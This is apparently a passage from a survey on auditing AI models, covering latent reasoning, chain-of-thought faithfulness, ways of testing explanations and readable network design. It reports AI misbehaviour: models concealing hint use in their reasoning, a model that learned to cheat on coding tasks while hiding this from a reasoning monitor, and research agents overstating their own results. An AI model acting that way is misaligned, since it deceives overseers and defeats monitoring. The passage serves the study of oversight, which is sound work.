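A newer paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026), reports even closer agreement. When Mamba's features were compared with those of a smaller Pythia model, 99.98% clustered near the top of the similarity scale. Nagaraj calls the support preliminary. The figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.81 that Wang and colleagues got from a single model, though the different measure of similarity may explain much of the gap.

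### Carrying findings from one model to another

Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models, can also compare models when neither was derived from the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The method first matches up stretches of text, since the models divide words into tokens differently. Like Delta-Crosscoder, it reserves some features for differences between the models, with a separate set for each.

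To check the shared features, the researchers took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, rebuilt it from the matching features in Qwen and used it to steer Qwen, which became sycophantic in much the same way. The features found in only one model included support for Chinese government positions in Qwen and a refusal to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Reserving features for one model also produced more false alarms in artificial data, so each apparent difference needs its own test. All four models are transformers, so the method may not work as well between a transformer and Mamba.

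In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small model's. They scored the importance of 528 components in a one-billion-weight Llama 3 model, then learned a table that converts these into scores for the 700 components of a three-billion-weight version. On tasks not used to learn the table, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on a measure of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones.

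The predicted circuits scored higher only because the direct method failed at arithmetic, where it scored 0.25 and 0.26. On the other four tasks, the direct method averaged 0.44 and prediction averaged 0.41. On one set of science questions, prediction scored 0.47 with the small model's real scores and 0.40 with scrambled ones, so part of its success didn't depend on the small model's circuit. Prediction also worked less well when the two models differed more in size, and for Qwen models.

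This approach could still suit AI-designed architectures, because the search leaves behind small trained versions of the same design. An auditor could look for a circuit in one of those and use it to guess what the full-size model contains.

### How much a new design resets the work

Sharma and colleagues suggest that different designs recall facts in similar places because they all read from left to right. The end of a name is the first point where the text identifies its subject, so it is a useful place for a model that reads in order to look up facts. They expect future models that read this way to recall facts there too.

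Kong, Lee and Jo found that converting a transformer into a diffusion model, which can fill in words in any order, moved much of its computation to earlier layers on two of four tasks. They also found that individual components became less specialised. The order in which a model handles text may therefore matter more to an auditor than whether its layers use attention.

The evidence favours partial convergence. Features and general methods often carry over from transformers, but the parts that implement them do not. An auditor can therefore reuse hypotheses from transformers but has to locate those parts again. This may not hold for every design, because the recurrent models in these experiments had at most about seven billion weights, all had a shared stream, and people designed all of them. ASI-ARCH's layers are closest to RWKV's, which also build on linear attention, so steering and the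 tuned lens are sensible tools to try first.

### Models that reason in hidden states

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token. To solve harder problems, most leading models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and read them back as input. People and simpler, more trusted models can read these steps too, which Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls an accidental safety benefit. If a loan model writes that an applicant's cheap phone suggests a low income, an auditor can find the problem by searching the logs, without access to the weights.

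Some newer designs reason without writing out the intermediate steps as text, so there is no written reasoning to read. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, which feeds the last layer's activity straight back in as the next input. This passes much more information between steps than text does. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while the activity of the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers.

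The issue became prominent in September 2026. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also meant the model would reveal less of its thinking. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

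Small models of this kind have proved partly readable. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that train a model to replace written steps with six hidden ones. They first checked whether the hidden steps mattered by making the models answer early. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps, so those steps contained no reasoning that an auditor needed to decode.

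On arithmetic problems, the steps did matter. One problem asks how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. Converting the hidden states into words produced 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Across the four models, the researchers found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems when they let numbers from the question count as part of the solution. Random solutions from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time.

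They also tested a way to recover the steps without knowing the solution. If a hidden state seems to hold the result of 10 × 3, changing the 3 in the question to a 4 should change the stored value from 30 to 40. In the most readable model, every step passed at least one of three such tests in 93% of correct answers, and every step passed all three in 67%. The method recovered far fewer solutions when the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation.

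Both methods learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps resemble written ones. Models that learn to reason in hidden states from the start may be much harder to read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for readable steps in Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, and found limited evidence of them. The results depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, so an auditor should be wary of steps that appear with only one decoder.

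### How far to trust written reasoning

Written reasoning is useful evidence about a model's computation, but it is not a record of it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned this only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that the result also depends on where and how a prompt delivers such cues, so one test can't establish whether a model's written reasoning is reliable.

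A model's written reasoning can help expose misconduct even when it is incomplete. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. An auditor should ask whether the developer ever trained the model this way.

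*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the chain of thought matches the model's computation, from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use it to catch problems. Developers' published figures don't establish either. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both test faithfulness and publish the results, but their testing and reporting methods differ. Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

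### A protocol for an unfamiliar design

An auditor can start with tests that make no assumptions about the architecture and add more specialised tools only after checking them.

1. Test inputs and outputs. Change one detail of a prompt at a time, such as the applicant's phone, and record how the answer changes. If the model writes out its reasoning, cut the text short or alter a step. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that text.
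2. Read the code and list every path by which one token can affect another, including convolutions, recurrent states and gates. Check whether the layers share a stream and whether the model feeds hidden states back as input.
3. Choose a behaviour with a known solution, such as the names task. *MIB* (2025) gives the rule: choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. In GPT-2, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), some attention heads produce the right name and others suppress the wrong one. A design without heads must do this differently, so the auditor should look for the same rule, not the same parts.
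4. Try general interventions on that behaviour, starting with probes, steering and patching on the shared stream. Copying a run's activity into itself should change nothing. Copying activity from a prompt with the names swapped should switch the answer at some layer and position. The auditor should check neighbouring positions too, since Mamba stores names one place late.
5. Add tools built for the architecture, such as patching the recurrent state or one gated path. Repeat each experiment with the gates or routers held fixed to separate direct effects from rerouting.
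6. Plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a copy of the model, as Paulo and colleagues did with "Bob", and see which tools find it. This tests the tools on something closer to the hidden behaviour an audit is looking for.

A tool that misses the known or planted behaviour can't support a finding that the model is free of others.

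## Testing whether an explanation is true

A tool that finds a planted behaviour can still give a false explanation of one that wasn't planted, so an auditor has to test the explanation itself. The four main tests are to predict the model's outputs on unseen cases, intervene on the parts named in the explanation, run the same method on a network with random weights, and look for a rival explanation that fits equally well. Prediction comes first because it takes little compute and doesn't require access to the weights.

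A vague explanation such as "This layer handles risk" can't fail any of these tests, because it is compatible with almost any result. A specific one, such as "Neuron 212 is active when debts exceed 40% of income, and switching it off makes the model approve these applicants", could be wrong about when the neuron is active or about what happens when it is switched off.

### Predicting unseen cases

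The auditor gives the explanation to someone who hasn't seen the model's answers, asks them to predict its answers to new inputs, and compares the share they get right with a baseline. If a loan model approves 90% of applicants, predicting approval every time is right for 90% of them, so an explanation that scores 92% adds little.

The choice of test cases matters just as much. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description as loose as "American places" might do nearly as well. Comparison passages about Utah would be a harder test because the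 loose description fits them too.

New cases should also come from a different source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but those from another shared a different theme. An explanation based on one dataset could therefore pass a test on held-out sentences from that dataset and still be wrong.

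### A good predictor that names the wrong cause

Suppose a loan model has two neurons. If D is the applicant's debts as a percentage of income and P is the price of the applicant's phone in dollars, they compute

A = ReLU(D − 40) / 10, B = ReLU(300 − P) / 100.

The model rejects anyone whose risk, 0.1A + B, is above 0.5. An auditor who doesn't know this proposes that the model rejects people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and that neuron A determines the decision. The table shows six applicants the auditor hadn't seen. Each of the last two columns gives the risk with one neuron set to zero.

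| Debts | Phone | A | B | Risk | Decision | Risk without A | Risk without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | $600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | $400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | $200 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Reject | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 60% | $150 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Reject | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 70% | $100 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | Reject | 2.0 | 0.3 |

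The explanation predicts all six decisions correctly. If it were true, switching off neuron A should turn the three rejections into approvals, but the model still rejects all three. Switching off neuron B makes it approve them. The model is rejecting people with cheap phones, and the explanation predicted its decisions only because the applicants with heavy debts also had cheap phones.

An auditor without the weights could find this out by changing one application at a time. If the applicant whose debts are 50% of income has a $900 phone, the model calculates a risk of 0.1 and approves the loan. No such applicant appears in the data, so the auditor has to invent one.

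### What an intervention can get wrong

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed activity. In the loan example, B averages 0.75 over the six applicants. If the auditor sets B to that average instead of zero, everyone's risk is at least 0.75 and the model rejects all six. Someone who looked only at the three applicants the model had already rejected would see no change and might conclude that B doesn't matter.

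*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, shows the same problem in real circuits. Small changes in how researchers ablate a circuit can greatly change how faithful it appears. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows the ablation method, and an auditor should try at least two methods. Ablation can also hide a part's importance when backup parts take over its function, as happened in evolved controllers.

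In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a test of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work they present as preliminary. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They considered several explanations, including that the statement made the model believe the wrong answer was true. They settled on the explanation that features for harm and refusal together keep certain attention heads from reading the correct option.

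To test this, they turned down a single refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. This is strong evidence that the feature causes the wrong answers, but weaker evidence for the claim about attention, because other computations may also depend on that feature. Changing only what the attention heads receive would test that claim directly.

### A random network as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any pattern a method finds in it must come from the method, the architecture or the data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this fact to test methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that a classifier relied on. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some methods produced almost the same highlights. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, and couldn't have explained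 what the classifier had learned.

Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar check in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on random and trained transformers, then used an automated system to describe the features and score the descriptions. The scores were similar for both. One likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure, and even a random network preserves some of it.

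An auditor can subtract a method's score on the control from its score on the trained model. Suppose a probe predicts an applicant's income band from a loan model's activations with 85% accuracy, and from those of an untrained copy with random weights with 82%. Only the three-point difference is evidence of what the model learned. For an AI-designed architecture, the random copy also shows how much the architecture contributes without training. If a method scores about as well on the random copy as on the trained model, its explanation may still be true, but the score isn't evidence for it.

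### Rival explanations

Two different explanations can fit every output of a model. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, much as nine o'clock plus five hours makes two o'clock. The networks place the numbers around a circle and then get the correct answer in one of two ways. Some add the two angles, which is the "clock" algorithm, while others find the midpoint between the two points and read the answer from its direction, which is the "pizza" algorithm.

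The two explanations do make different predictions about the strength of the answer. The midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle is

|cos(π(a − b) / 59)|.

If 59 numbers are spaced evenly in order around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two neighbours is 0.999 from the centre, but the midpoint between two numbers 29 apart is only 0.027 from it. A pizza network uses the midpoint's direction, which is hard to use when the midpoint is so close to the centre. It should therefore produce weaker scores for some pairs than for others, depending on how far apart the numbers are, while a clock network should not. Each network uses several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer on another. Zhong and colleagues used the difference in scores to tell the two kinds of network apart.

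Whether the two explanations conflict depends on how detailed they need to be. The 2025 paper on a universal algorithm for modular addition argues that both describe versions of a single, more abstract method. An auditor who only needs to know which problem the network solves could accept either explanation, but someone who plans to edit the weights has to know which version the network uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for every rival explanation of networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. They trained the networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Several different circuits reproduced the full network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, more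 than one matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

These results show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They come from toy networks, so they don't show how many competing circuits could explain a large model's behavior. An auditor doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. If every circuit that fits the loan decisions includes the phone neuron, the finding about phones holds whichever circuit is right. If only some of them include it, the auditor needs a new test whose result depends on which circuit is right.

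### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

People usually want the smallest circuit that performs a behaviour, because it should be the easiest to read. Checking every possible circuit is impractical, since even 60 components have more than a billion billion subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard for ordinary layered networks. This means that no method for solving them can stay fast on every network as size grows unless P = NP, which is an open question. Some versions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

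These proofs concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less demanding versions of the problem can be solved quickly. Suppose an auditor lists a network's 1,000 neurons in any order and removes them from the top of the list. The behaviour is present with none removed and absent with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. The auditor can find such a point in about ten tests by halving the range each time. The remaining neurons form a circuit that produces the behaviour, and the auditor knows one neuron that this circuit needs, but hundreds of the others may be unnecessary.

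Tools that find circuits in large models also rely on shortcuts. The circuits they find work but aren't necessarily the smallest that do, so a neuron's absence from one isn't evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced AI will make decisions for which no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His example is a mortgage model that considers 100 details about each applicant. A full explanation would list every detail and its weight, which would help nobody. An explanation that named only the two most important details would be inaccurate, he argues, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

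The argument then turns to counting. A useful explanation must be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and Yampolskiy treats this as lossless compression. Write the decision, with the model and data behind it, as a string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but the number of shorter strings is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1.

Therefore, no scheme can give every string its own shorter code. Fewer than one in 512 strings can have a code at least ten bits shorter, so most strings barely compress.

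The counting step correctly shows that some decisions resist compression, but it doesn't show that the audited ones do, because the models people audit are not a random sample of all possible strings. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each loan applicant, there are 1,024 kinds of applicant and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lending rules, nearly all of which are patternless lists. If good decisions followed a patternless list, examples of some kinds of applicant would reveal nothing about the rest. A model that does well on kinds of applicant it never trained on has therefore found some regularity, though the counting step can't establish whether a person could follow that regularity.

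The mortgage example also treats the score and the decision as the same thing. A model might add up 100 contributions and approve any total of zero or more. If one applicant's debts and missed payments together contribute −6, and each of the other 98 details can add at most 0.05, or 4.9 altogether, the total can't exceed −1.1. "Rejected because of debts and missed payments" is then a completely accurate explanation of the decision, even though it omits 98 details. Finding the shortest such explanation is easy for an additive model, but Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that it is hard for networks with several layers.

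Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that an AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain. He answers that these wouldn't be the best decisions and that worse ones might be unsafe. This may be true in some cases, but he doesn't show how much the restriction would reduce performance. He also treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs, then appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. But any decision a network has already made came from a finite computation, so a full trace of that computation always exists.

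He accepts that narrow systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, can be fully explained. Yet he concludes that no "non-trivial explanation" can be both accurate and understandable, a much broader claim than the one he makes about certain decisions. The explanation of the evolved neuron as a one-bit memory with exact switching points is a small counterexample. The trade-off between length and accuracy remains, but an auditor can manage it by reporting how often the short explanation fails and on which inputs, instead of claiming that it is complete.

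### Who checks an explanation written by AI

Nobody could describe millions of neurons by hand, so AI systems now write many of the explanations. Tigges and colleagues had research agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which a judge model then used to predict the neurons' activity. AI did both jobs, but the predictions were scored against the neurons' measured activity, so a convincing but false description would have lost marks.

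Other explanations have no such safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training doesn't explicitly reward their natural language autoencoders for faithful descriptions. Epoch AI found in tests that research agents overstated results in their own write-ups. A second AI could review such accounts, but the evidence on AI judges is discouraging for claims that can't be measured.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell better AI safety research proposals from worse ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Human researchers would agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60%. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models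 scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, the standard error of a score from random guessing is about five points. Fable 5's result is therefore only about two standard errors above chance, and a model that scores slightly under 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The gap from human researchers is harder to attribute to chance. Judging a proposal differs from judging an explanation, but both can require recognising a weak argument before an experiment exposes it.

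Models do much better on questions that experiments can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each task, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental compute to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

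These results suggest using AI to design experiments that might refute an explanation, writing down the predictions beforehand, and judging the explanation by the measurements. Where a judge's opinion is unavoidable, the auditor should include some explanations known to be false, to estimate how often the judge accepts them. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true explanations and 30% of false ones. If half of 100 explanations are true, it accepts 45 true ones and 15 false ones, so a quarter of the accepted explanations are wrong. A person should therefore check a sample of the accepted explanations.

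### Whether people can learn what a model knows

An accurate explanation is no use to people who can't understand it. Yampolskiy predicts this problem with superintelligent systems and compares it to explaining quantum physics to a small child. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tested a milder case with AlphaZero, the company's chess program, which plays better than any human.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were uncommon in human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. All four did better on new puzzles afterward.

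The grandmasters learned from positions alone, without a verbal explanation. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, but it was hard to tell how complete that understanding was. Four players are a small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement.

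The study is still a useful template for testing comprehension. An auditor can ask loan officers to predict a model's decisions, show them examples chosen to illustrate one concept, and test them again on new applications. Comparing them with a second group that sees randomly chosen examples would show how much of the improvement comes from practice. Better predictions would mean the officers had learned something about the model's behaviour, but an intervention would still be needed to show that the model uses the concept. Chess suits this method because it has an endless supply of puzzles with clear answers, whereas science has no obvious equivalent, as Newsroom America points out.

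### Whether neurons are already readable

Explanations would be easier to test if they could refer to a network's own neurons rather than to features, because the sparse autoencoders that extract features can make errors. Researchers turned to features because many neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Tigges and colleagues did their study. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

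Cammarata thinks much of the apparent disorder comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

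The architecture also affected interpretability. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata added now-standard improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% were.

Cammarata says that the 90% figure changes with the threshold for weak activity and with whether closely related meanings count as one job. People may also be able to find a link, after the fact, between almost any two things a neuron responds to. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next branch before anyone had seen it.

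Tigges and colleagues ran some of the missing tests. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also removed individual neurons and replaced them with activity simulated from the written descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These results are much better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would probably have failed the tests.

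Independent work supports part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. On questions that went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons handled separate steps, and steering them changed the answer. An auditor with a narrow question may therefore be able to work with neurons directly.

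The results are less clear-cut for a model's behaviour as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep the rise in their loss to 2.9% or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues used needed 12% of its active neurons once the count included a group that their test had left untouched. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

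Other researchers doubt that the claim changes much. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it gave much reason to change his views. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

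ARC has applied Hilton's demanding standard to its own work. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432 weights, and the team could not fully explain it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned away from full explanations. It used to try to break a network into parts and describe how they interact to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.).

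Difficulty was only one of Anthropic's reasons. Lindsey also cites recent misconduct by models, which needed investigating, and says that models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a less reliable guide to it. Tools that translate internal activity into words have progressed faster than complete accounts, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

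Cammarata's evidence is compatible with Anthropic's decision because the evidence concerns individual neurons and the decision concerns how neurons work together. If the 90% figure also held for the largest Gemma 3 model, about 257,000 of the 286,000 neurons it needs for a single token would have one main job, and nearly 29,000 would not. Even if every neuron's description were correct, nobody could read them all, and they would still leave out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

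## Choosing a search that yields readable models

Explaining a finished model is slow, partly because nobody designed it to be explained. A lender commissioning a model can instead ask for one that is easier to read, which means changing how the search proceeds or adding readability to its objective. The best evidence that the search method affects readability comes from small networks that generate images.

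### The Picbreeder networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. Running the network on every point of a grid produces the whole image.

This also makes the inside of the network visible. Recording one neuron's activity at every point gives a picture of everything that neuron does across all the network's inputs. Nobody could draw such a picture for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

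The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time. A visitor chose one or more, and the site made the next generation by randomly changing the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons and connections. Visitors could also continue from an image someone else had published. The networks started very small, and the site as a whole had no target. One line of descent led to an image of a skull in 74 generations.

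Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. They first rewrote the evolved network in standard layers, without changing its computation. They then gave the second network the same layers with random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps. The two skulls look the same, but the neurons in the two networks produce different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the patterns are irregular, and the two sides don't match until the final layer.

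Kumar and colleagues call this patchwork a fractured entangled representation (FER). It is fractured because the network splits one concept into separate pieces, and entangled because unrelated concepts interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network represents each concept once and separately from unrelated ones.

A tiny example shows why fracture matters. Suppose the brightness of a point should depend only on its distance from the vertical centre line. A unified network could compute w|x|, with one weight for both sides. A fractured network could compute

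w₁ · ReLU(x) + w₂ · ReLU(−x),

with a separate weight for each side. If every weight is 1, both networks give 0.4 at x = 0.4 and at x = −0.4. Raising w to 1.5 changes both sides to 0.6. Raising only w₁ to 1.5 changes the right side to 0.6 and leaves the left at 0.4, so the symmetry is gone.

Kumar and colleagues did the same to the real networks with what they call a weight sweep, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the image. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the gradient-trained skull, changing any weight only distorted the image. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, and a single weight in the evolved apple changed the angle of its stem. An auditor could explain much of an evolved network like these by listing what its weights control, and could check each entry by changing one weight.

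Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gradient-trained network was just as orderly in directions that combine several neurons. They examined the directions along which each layer's activity varied most, but saw only slightly more order. Changing weights in random combinations still distorted the gradient-trained skull, while the evolved skull kept its symmetry. Networks built only with ReLU were also disorderly, so the mixture of unusual functions in the neurons wasn't the cause of the disorder.

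### Why evolution alone is not the answer

This is strong evidence that networks with identical behaviour can be organised very differently inside, but weaker evidence about what causes the difference. It covers only three images, and Kumar and colleagues judged mostly by eye how orderly the networks were. The evolved networks also had few connections, so most of the weights in their layered versions must be zero, whereas gradient descent started with random values for all the weights. When the researchers tried gradient descent on the skull network's original, sparser layout, all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of having fewer connections.

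People also selected the images on Picbreeder, and people tend to like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything that resembled a skull, and the later images inherited it. A lender can't easily copy this process, because people can't choose among 15 loan models by how they look.

Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards one fixed goal would usually produce FER as well. An earlier experiment supports this. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made each of six Picbreeder images the target of a new search, using the same evolutionary software but with a program doing the selecting. The search produced much larger networks than the originals for the simpler images and failed to reproduce the more complex ones.

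The skull's ancestors suggest why. They looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that kept whatever most resembled a skull would probably have discarded them. So a buyer who asks only for evolution instead of gradient descent should not expect a more readable model.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for different kinds of things. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It may have learned one general method, or just enough special cases.

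Gradient descent can produce orderly representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers can keep independent facts in separate sets of directions. Suppose a text depends on five independent hidden conditions, each with three possible states. Storing a probability for every combination would take 3⁵ = 243 numbers. Because the conditions are independent, a model can instead store the probabilities for each one separately in 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 numbers without losing information. This saving somewhat favors keeping the conditions separate, at least when the data have this structure.

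### Training a network to be regular

A follow-up to this work tries to get Picbreeder's kind of order from gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network, called a unified factored organiser (UFO), alongside the main one. The version closest to Picbreeder works like this:

1. Record each neuron's activity on every input and rescale it to a standard size, so that the main network can't avoid the penalty by making its activity weaker.
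2. Have the organiser, an autoencoder, compress each neuron's picture and rebuild it. For the butterfly, it had to rebuild 65,536 points from two numbers and a label giving the neuron's layer and type.
3. Train the main network to reduce

   task error + λ · rebuilding error,

   where λ sets how much regularity counts. It starts at zero, so the network can begin to learn its task first.
4. Train the organiser only on the points it already rebuilds best, so that it doesn't learn to accommodate irregular patterns.

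In the successful runs, the neurons' pictures were simpler and more often symmetrical than those from ordinary training, and some clearly showed the butterfly's main shape. However, these runs drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse. Other runs drew the butterfly badly because of unlucky random starting weights or poor settings.

One of the successful networks had many neurons with nearly the same picture. These copies score well under the organiser because a repeated simple pattern is easy to compress. But UFR requires a network to represent each concept only once, so the score rewarded regularity without ensuring that representations were unified. Ablating one copy might have no effect, as with backup neurons in an evolved controller.

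Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether organisers help a network learn. They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The networks trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks on this task typically memorise their half quickly, get almost all the other problems wrong for a long time, and then rather suddenly learn to solve them. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

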